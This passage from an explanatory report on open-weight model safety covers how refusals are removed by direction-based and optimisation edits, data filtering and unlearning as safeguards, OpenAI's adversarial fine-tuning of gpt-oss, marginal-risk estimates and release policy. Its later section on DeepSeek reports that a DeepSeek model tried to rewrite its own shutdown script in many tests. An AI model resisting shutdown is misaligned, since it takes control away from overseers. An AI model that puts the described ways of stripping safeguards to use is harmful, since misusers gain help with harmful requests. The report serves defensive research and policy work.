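Developers may also make models harder to edit by changing how they train them, without adding a special defence. Young tested this by removing refusal from the older and newer releases in five pairs of open models, then giving each edited model 972 harmful requests that were not used to choose the edits. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the newer model in each pair refused.

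| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small, 2024 and 2025 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the newer models scored between 1 point lower and 37 points higher on refusal than the older ones. Some of these gains don't show resistance to removal, because the newer Qwen models already refused more than the older ones before editing, by about the same margin. The newer Mistral model also refused more before editing, but the edits removed its entire advantage.

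OLMo is the clearest case of real resistance, because the two original models refused almost equally often. It is also the only pair whose increase exceeded the variation Young expected between repeated runs, by either of his two estimates. He edited each of the larger models only once with each method, but when he repeated the edits on the two smallest models, refusal rates typically changed by 9 points and in one case by 25. Gemma's smaller increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, and the newer model refused less on the other requests.

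OLMo 3.1 resisted direction-based removal but not other edits. Direction-based removal left it refusing between 42% and 68% of the requests, depending on the version. An edit that changes the weights by optimisation, without estimating a direction, reduced this to 11%. An altered copy that was already public refused only 0.7%, and its general ability had hardly changed. A published copy of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14% for the best of Young's own edits. His figures therefore show how much refusal remains after a limited search, and a more determined attacker can remove more of it.

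In the four larger pairs, a separate judge classified only about three-quarters of the unrefused responses as harmful. Even so, the results give little evidence that newer models are generally becoming harder to edit. A developer who wants to know how well a particular release resists editing has to test that release with more than one kind of edit.

### Long chains of thought and other edits

Almost all of this evidence concerns refusal in models that answer directly. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, and Brugere and colleagues did not test long chains of thought or edits to doubt, abstention or reflection. Brugere and colleagues list direction removal, supplied openings and text jailbreaks as the attacks other researchers used to test DeepRefusal, extended refusals and refusal aliases. The INSEP comparison includes Qwen3 14B, which can reason before it answers,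 but the paper reports no separate results for its reasoning. Young ran the tests with reasoning switched off.

Reasoning could weaken a defence like INSEP, which measures separability just before the model begins to respond. Yang and colleagues found that the chain of thought, which comes after that point, can still change the outcome. A model trained to refuse after a short compliant opening faces a much harder test when a long chain of thought argues for compliance.

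Abstention edits, which also removed most refusals in the experiments by Lim and colleagues, are another possible way around these defences. INSEP makes harmful requests look more like harmless ones along the refusal direction, but nothing in its training reduces the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Steering against abstention might therefore still remove refusals in a defended model. It might work less well if the defence has made refusal depend on signals that abstention doesn't share. Testing this would take little more than running the existing abstention edits on defended models.

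Hedging and self-checking have even less protection. The losses in ReFAT, ART and INSEP reward refusals, safe responses and ordinary helpful answers. None of them trains a model to keep hedging or self-checking while someone suppresses those behaviours, so an edit could still make a model overconfident or careless even if it keeps refusing harmful requests.

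## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with harmful requests, but can't give it facts it never learned. The safety gap depends on both compliance and accuracy. Refusal training lowers only compliance, which an edit can raise again. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model lowers accuracy, and steering and direction removal have no obvious way to restore it.

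In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text with the medical content removed, gave them ordinary chat training without refusals, and asked them common health questions. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and others were fluent but false. Someone who removed the refusals from a model that had never learned about dangerous pathogens would probably get similar answers.

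### Filtering before training, unlearning after it

A developer can keep knowledge of a subject out of a model by deleting text about it from the training data, which is called filtering. The alternative is unlearning, further training that tries to suppress what a finished model knows. One common unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random vector while holding its activations on other text in place. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activations on the unwanted subject at right angles to their original direction.

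Unlearning takes much less compute because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but the knowledge tends to come back. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom *Deep Ignorance* quotes, think fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact.

The best evidence for this is an attack in *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models on general Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models it had protected again answered questions related to biological weapons. The articles could hardly have taught them the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Models trained on filtered text did not improve at all on these questions.

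An unlearned model can also look safer than a filtered one until someone attacks it. Rathi and Radford's RMU model was initially much worse at predicting medical text than their filtered models, but it recovered almost immediately under fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the best filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an ordinary model.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

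O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but was otherwise normal. Their filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these and go straight into the training set. The rest go through a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which selects the documents to drop. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

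The researchers trained the models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For the first 500 billion tokens, they removed every document flagged by keywords, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. For the final 50 billion tokens, they compared this keyword-only approach with the full filter, which kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each possible answer to a biology question without being shown the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge outside biology or in common-sense reasoning. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

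The researchers also tried an attack on the activations, which was the closest the study came to steering. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions by a surprising amount, but it failed when the models couldn't see the options. The researchers suspect that it improved the models' guessing rather than their knowledge. Guessing can be effective on such tests. For example, always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original version of this one.

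However, these models were weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version got half the questions right on a standard test of this knowledge, and none of the models had chat training. The experiment shows that filtering can work at this size, but it may not work as well on a model that learns more from each document.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard in about ten hours on one high-end chip, for roughly $50.

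That condition matters because most attackers lack the expertise to assemble a collection of truly dangerous material. The test questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used are fairly harmless stand-ins, yet they cost their creators over $200,000, and the dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much effort it would take or how good the collection would have to be.

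Maiwald and colleagues tested the case where the attacker does have the missing data. They trained protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions for others. This loss was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

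This seriously challenges filtering as a safeguard for specialised biology models, whose developers already use it. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the attack used the same sequences the filter had removed. The computation the attack needed also rose steeply with model size, from under 0.5 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations).

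Rathi and Radford tried to make filtering more durable by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article on hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about salmonella, and dropping the whole article wastes the rest. Their largest model did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

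Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the deleted documents to use. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss, instead of lowering it, on medical documents that the filter had removed:

θ′ = θ + c·η·g

This is the fine-tuning step with its sign reversed, and c makes it three to five times larger. The model therefore gets worse at medicine throughout its training, while it is still forming the abilities that medicine would share with other subjects. The table shows how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model perform as well on such text as an unfiltered model.

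| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, suppression made the attack take about 20 times as long as filtering alone did. It hardly affected performance on general text but somewhat reduced performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine. Unlearning added little at any size.

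The first row is more worrying than the last is encouraging. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, whereas the Deep Ignorance models withstood 300 million. The measure probably explains part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi counted a safeguard as undone when the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, and a model can get much closer to that level just by learning the articles' vocabulary and style. Their unfiltered models were also small and had little medical knowledge for the other models to match. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models stayed behind the filtered ones even after a much longer attack. Still, "filtering resists fine-tuning" can describe results that differ by a factor of thousands, so a developer who relies on that claim should say which measure they used.

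### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

These experiments all concern biology or medicine, but in October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not add to what freely available models can do.

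Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. K3 was already capable. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found it better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2, which had led open-weight models in June.

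Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by fewer than 10. The most likely explanation is that most of the gain came from getting better at programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it goes wrong, and write and test a program that triggers the error. Fixing bugs takes nearly all the same skills, so no filter can remove them and leave a model that anyone would want for coding.

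The small drop has other possible explanations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so the cuts apparently left in place whatever K3 already knew about hacking. A developer who filtered from the start of training might see a larger drop. The cuts may also have been light. And the fall from 90.5% to 81% looks bigger when measured by failures, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled.

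The released model is still very capable at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. The cuts did put its score on Moonshot's test below the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model. Moonshot therefore kept roughly to its stated aim, but an attacker who wanted the higher-scoring model could download V4.1-Flash.

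Casper and colleagues had listed this as an open problem, because attacking and defending computers require much of the same knowledge. Their review of earlier work suggests that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, and works poorly on narrow topics within a field. Its effectiveness also depends on how the filtering is done. They cite Wallace and colleagues (2025), who found one form of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

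Many other misuses need no special knowledge. Fraudulent emails, harassment and propaganda require only fluent writing and some sense of what people respond to, both of which are common in ordinary text.

### Supplying or rebuilding what is missing

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did badly on their own but well when given the abstract. A person could supply the information by pasting in text or connecting the model to a search engine.

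Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using such passages, even when the passages contained the answer. This is a good reason to combine it with filtering, despite its weakness against fine-tuning. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that when the information is easy to find, the model adds little, since the attacker could read it directly. That is true of a single fact, but it's less convincing for someone who has found twenty technical papers and can't follow them. A good general model is good at explaining and combining sources, and filtering is designed to leave those abilities intact.

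A model may also work out some of the missing material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from stray phrases in otherwise English documents. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred general facts from scattered hints. They say it is unknown whether a dangerous ability could emerge from documents that passed a filter, or whether larger models, which learn more from less data, will need stricter filters. Reasoning models add to the concern because a long chain of thought gives them more room to derive information that was missing from their training data. However, many steps in laboratory work depend on details that people discovered by trial and error, which reasoning alone is unlikely to recover.

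Training the model on false information did not solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then added these versions to the training text. The filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous subject afterwards, perhaps because they learned to recognise plausible answers even from incorrect biology.

### Why filtering cannot protect doubt or self-checking

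Filtering training data withholds knowledge that an attacker wants. It can't prevent edits that suppress doubt and checking in a model's reasoning, because the developer wants the model to have those behaviours. The model needs examples to learn them, and once it has, someone with the weights can suppress them.

A developer could instead delete overconfident writing, so that the model never learned to state a guess as fact. But most text consists of flat statements, and the model needs to be able to make them when its answer is correct. Checking is also common in text, including worked mathematics, repair manuals and arguments between strangers. Ward and colleagues found part of the signal for backtracking in a model before it had any reasoning training.

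Experiments on other general tendencies support this. Maini and colleagues (2025) trained models on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues attacked those models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, while a propensity such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any data. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering has worked in some experiments and not in others.

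Filtering a model's knowledge and suppressing its expressions of doubt could also make each other worse. Those expressions are one of the few signs a reader has of where the filtered model's knowledge is missing. If someone suppressed them and shared the model, a biology student who asked an innocent question near the edge of the filtered subject could get an invented answer in the same confident tone as a correct one.

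## Deciding whether to release the weights

No safeguard tested so far reliably keeps an open-weight model refusing harmful requests once a determined person has a copy. A developer should therefore assume that a copy altered to remove refusals will circulate and cannot be recalled. The decision to release the weights then depends on how much more harm people could do with that copy than they already can without it.

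### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

added harm = would-be misusers × share who obtain an edited copy × rise in their chance of success × harm per success

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year want to commit a certain crime, 90% of them obtain an edited copy of a new model, and the copy raises each user's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points over existing tools. The release then adds 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.005 = 4.5 successful crimes a year. If only 45% obtain a copy, it adds 2.25. If an older model already provides the same help, the release adds none, however many people download it.

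The harm per success can matter more than the other three numbers together. A developer might accept 4.5 extra frauds a year in return for a widely useful model, but no sensible developer would accept 4.5 extra releases of a dangerous virus. Developers therefore have to estimate the risk from each kind of misuse separately.

The rise in the chance of success is the hardest number to measure. If the people in the example succeeded 1% of the time without the model, and the uncertainty range from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial applied to them, the effect of the release might range from preventing about two crimes a year to adding about 15. The formula is more useful for finding which number a decision depends on than for producing a reliable estimate.

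It also misses a danger that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten developers publish in turn, and each model raises the chance of success by 0.05 points over the one before. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds only 0.45 crimes a year, but the ten together add 4.5. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) warns about this gradual increase and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is regardless of what else is available.

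### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe the most thorough test of this kind that a developer has published. Before the company released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, they tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They assumed that an attacker could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch, and that the attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of over a million dollars.

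They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser and trained on several question sets, including one on finding errors that another model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. The hacking version trained on 264 competition puzzles.

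The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It found fewer errors in laboratory protocols than human experts did.

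On one test of long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of 20%.

Hacking ability improved little, partly because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably expose an intruder.

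These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after strong fine-tuning. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models.

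OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models it was compared with. This probably made gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger than it was, which is a safer mistake than understating it. Other choices could have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger: the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the documents filtered out of the original training data were not restored. The conclusion also applies only to the time it was made, since open models from 2026 can carry out attacks on simulated networks that gpt-oss could not begin.

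METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask whether releasing the model was wise. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table shows eight.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not say what result would have counted as High. The company said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore judge how OpenAI ran the test but not whether the model passed. The review also left out the possibility of a well-funded company retraining the model for biology research and publishing the result, which less capable attackers could then use.

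### What a release test should include

A developer should first try to remove the model's safeguards using more than one method. OLMo 3.1 still refused many requests after direction-based removal but few after another edit, so testing only one method can make a model seem safer than it is. The developer should let a reasoning model write its chain of thought with the edit in place, as an attacker would, and then check whether its answers are correct and useful.

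Testers should next try the strongest fine-tuning that a plausible attacker could afford. A lone criminal may have a few hundred dollars to spend on computing, while a state or a large criminal group may have the million dollars or more that OpenAI assumed. Testers should also give the model a search engine and any documents that a filter removed. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have tested few other changes, such as deleting parts of a model, on models built to resist tampering.

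Wallace and colleagues changed gpt-oss through training and better tools, not by editing its activations. A fuller test would also steer the model against doubt, abstention and reflection, one at a time, and measure refusals, accuracy and confident errors after each edit. Abstention deserves the most attention because Lim and colleagues removed most refusals from several models using only harmless questions. Steering against doubt or reflection seems less useful to an attacker. Testing those edits would mainly show how badly an altered copy could mislead someone who downloaded it in good faith. That is useful to know, but it would seldom decide whether to release the weights.

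As a baseline, the testers should make the same changes to the best open-weight model already available, or at least test the altered copies of it that people have shared. Before they see any scores, they should also write down which result would stop the release. Otherwise, a company that has spent heavily on training can easily find reasons to treat a worrying score as acceptable.

The whole programme would cost more than most developers now spend on release tests, but far less than training a leading model costs. Direction removal would be the cheapest part.

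### What developers do

Casper and colleagues looked for safety measures in the documents of ten popular families of open-weight language models from 2025. The documents for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only those for gpt-oss reported tests of deliberate tampering. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, releasing the model in stages for safety, or tools for tracing copies. Developers may take safety measures they don't report, so these counts are minimums, but outsiders can't assess unreported tests.

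Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Chinese developers therefore largely determine what an attacker can download. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that separates the decision to release a model's weights from the decision to offer the model online. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), the company will place each model in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

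| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against set "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

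This procedure puts the idea of marginal risk into practice. It rates each danger separately, which is a strength because a model with average scores overall could still be the best available at hacking. But the comparison point rises with every release, so the tiers alone would not stop the drift that Wallace and colleagues describe. The red lines are meant to set an absolute limit, though DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to apply them and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

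A more basic gap is that the tests may leave in place the refusals that training put into the model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the tests as run without the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers. Switching those filters off makes sense, but the published accounts do not mention removing the trained refusals as well. A model could then do well in the tests because it declines to answer, as the released gpt-oss did on the biological threat questions, and behave quite differently soon after release, once someone has removed its refusals.

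The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, research, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. 刘 doubts whether companies in such a competitive industry will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek commissioned an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to assess one of its models in November. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

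Moonshot has put models online before publishing their weights. It offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government testing institutes published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights also came after its launch, by about eleven days. Eleven days is long enough to find an obvious problem but too short for a careful programme of fine-tuning and independent review.

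Chinese developers also have strong reasons to keep publishing. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, they first turned to open releases because they needed users, attention and feedback. The same article reports that Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source in July 2026. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that a company can give away its weights and still earn money, because many customers would rather pay for a hosted service than run a very large model themselves.

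The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, but that model was weaker than the company's best. Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or leave the field to China. The argument has some force, because withholding American models doesn't reduce what an attacker can do with a Chinese one. But releasing safer American models would reduce risk only if people switched to them, and an attacker would stay with the more capable ones.

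In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he leads, has never advocated banning such models. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, so his statement goes against the interest they attributed to him. The statement leaves open how to decide that a model has no dangerous capabilities, which is the purpose of the tests.

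### Recommendations from researchers

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open problems in five areas: curating training data, training for tamper resistance, testing models under tampering, what happens around a release, and what happens after it.

One recommendation is to research ways to give people partial access before full release. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can watch for misuse and stop the service. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct the server's layers, and the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slow. Another method lets the model run only on specially secured hardware, and a third encrypts it so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Current encryption methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands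 of times smaller than today's leading models.

The last area is tracing models after release. A watermark in the weights could identify the original model behind an altered copy, but compression, fine-tuning or merging can erase current watermarks. Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing weights, although doing so across all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. These tools would help investigators find out which models criminals use, and so improve the weak evidence on real incidents, but they do not prevent misuse.

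Casper and colleagues also ask developers to publish their risk assessments and evaluation methods as openly as their weights. They acknowledge that private companies gain little from this work, and that some developers' licence terms or technical barriers obstruct outside researchers who test safeguards in good faith. Developers can easily fix the second problem by promising not to act against these researchers.

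### The law in Europe, the United States and China

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, together with its weights and information about its architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from other developers. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

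The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public.

The EU's code of practice offers developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to a safety framework for identifying and reducing systemic risks. Their safety measures should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, taking into account how they distribute the model. No published safeguard for open weights meets this standard, strictly applied, against a capable attacker. A developer could still satisfy it by showing that the model has little dangerous ability.

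EU rules place few duties on people who remove a model's refusals. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, that is more than 3 × 10²⁴. Direction removal uses a tiny fraction of that, so a person who uploads an edited copy does not take on a provider's duties under this test, even if the edit removed every refusal. Computing power is a sensible threshold for changes that add capability, but it is a poor measure of changes to safety.

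In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It also called for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability and decide which ones count as a "covered frontier model". The test is based on a model's capabilities regardless of how its developer distributes it, so an open-weight model could in principle qualify. It is not publicly known whether the framework covers open weights in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were still withholding the details in November.

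According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Such a review matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a hosted model can still be withdrawn after release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. No order could have withdrawn a model already on thousands of private machines. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

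China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. If the final rules keep these terms, they would let the Chinese state delay the first publication of a powerful model's weights but not control copies afterwards. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but the simplified licensing suggests that it does not want to discourage open releases in general.

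### Websites that host models and companies that run them

After a release, only the websites that share altered models and the companies that run them for customers can still control their use. Hugging Face's content policy lets it remove uploads. Judging by its treatment of the altered copies of GLM-5.3, it acts against models with a stated harmful purpose, but not against models just because their refusals have been removed.

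That line is defensible, but an uploader can avoid crossing it by wording the model's description more carefully. Casper and colleagues note that platforms of this size also struggle to find the models that break their rules. A modest duty would be to label altered models clearly and say what changed. A label would warn people who might otherwise download an altered copy without knowing it, though it would not stop an attacker.

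It may be better to place stricter duties on inference providers, the companies that run open models for customers. Few people own the hardware to run a model with trillions of parameters, so many people who want to misuse the largest models would have to rent access. A provider can see who its customers are, how heavily they use a model, and whether the model has been altered. Lawmakers could require providers to check customers who make heavy use of models without refusals, much as banks check large transfers.

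The duty would not cover providers in countries without such rules, who could sell the same access, or people who run smaller models on home computers. In the earlier formula, platform rules reduce the share of people who obtain a usable copy. Halving that share would halve the added harm, which would be worthwhile even though the rules would affect the most capable attackers least.

### Benefits of openness and costs of irreversible spread

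Research is the clearest benefit of releasing the weights in this case, because outsiders needed editable weights to expose the weak defences. Developers could run such studies privately, but they would then choose what to examine and what to publish.

Besides keeping data private, open weights make users independent of the developer, because nobody can raise the price of their copy or switch it off. This is a practical concern, since customers who relied on Anthropic's models lost access for almost three weeks, through no fault of their own, when the models were withdrawn in June 2026. Users can depend on an open model because it cannot be recalled, but that is also true of a dangerous one.

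Public scrutiny is a more limited benefit of releasing the weights than supporters sometimes suggest. Outsiders can use the weights to test what a model does, but as Scientific American points out, the training data and development history can remain hidden. A model might contain a deliberate flaw that ordinary tests would not reveal. Scrutinising the weights is still far better than no scrutiny, and it becomes more effective as researchers develop better tools for reading activations.

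Casper and colleagues think some models might enable severe misuse if released openly, but they add that others might concentrate too much power in a few companies if kept closed. Which danger people give more weight to will depend on whether they worry more about criminals or about large companies and governments. Better tests can reduce disagreement about how dangerous a model is, but not about which of these dangers matters more.

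The main argument against releasing the weights is that a mistaken release cannot be reversed, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can release it later and lose only the benefits it would have provided in the meantime. When the danger is uncertain and the possible harm is very large, this difference favours waiting for better evidence.

Withholding the weights prevents less harm when others are about to publish a similar model. In the illustrative example, release added 4.5 crimes a year. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, withholding prevents at most 1.5 crimes. Developers can use this argument too freely, though, because each can cite the others' expected releases to justify its own. The argument is convincing when a comparable model already exists, but weaker when one is only predicted.

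### Four ways to release a model

| Option | What the developer can still do | What users gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Publish improved versions, which users can ignore | Private use, modification and research on the model's internals | Mistakes are permanent |
| Staged release | Stop or change course until the weights are out | The same benefits, but later | Early stages may miss what people will do with the weights |
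| Hosted access | Monitor use, fix faults, close accounts or withdraw the model | Use of the model, sometimes with supervised fine-tuning | Users depend on the company, and jailbreaks still work |
| Withholding | Choose any of the other options later | Nothing directly | Protection may end when a rival publishes |

Hosted access reduces misuse only if its safeguards work. Suppose they stop 90% of the 1,000 would-be misusers in the example. The model then adds 0.5 crimes a year instead of 4.5, provided it is no more capable than the open version would have been. If the safeguards are as easy to get around as those of GLM-5.3, hosting helps much less, though the company can still investigate and close accounts.

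Staged release is the most attractive option in principle, but a developer who only puts the model online for two weeks learns mainly how people misuse it through text, and little about how they could misuse it by editing the weights. The developer would learn more about edits by giving the weights to outside testers under contract and paying them to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the result. Any tester could leak the weights, so the group has to be small and have good security.

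Full release is reasonable if such tests show that a model is still weaker than existing open models in every dangerous area, because an attacker gains almost nothing and everyone else gains a good deal. Developers should be more cautious with a model that would become the most capable open one at hacking or biology. They should first offer it as a hosted service, let defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses, and publish the weights only if the altered version also stays below a limit set in advance. For help with biological weapons, that limit should hold even if a competitor has already crossed it, because one success could kill a great many people.

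## Publishing research on these edits

A paper that explains how refusal works inside a model usually also explains how to remove it. Researchers therefore face a smaller version of the developer's decision about whether to release weights, because nobody can recall a published method either. Unlike the developer, they can publish a result in pieces.

### The parts of a result

Suppose a team finds that a new open-weight model has a direction for doubt, and that removing it makes the model sound surer. They measure how much surer the model sounds and how its accuracy and refusals change. The team may also have code that repeats the experiment, the direction itself, a set of attack prompts, and a copy of the model with the edit made permanent. If they tested harmful requests, they also have the harmful answers.

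A developer who wants to make the next model harder to edit needs a paper's finding, the measured effect and preferably the code, but gains little from an edited copy of an earlier model. Someone who can't program can use only the edited copy.

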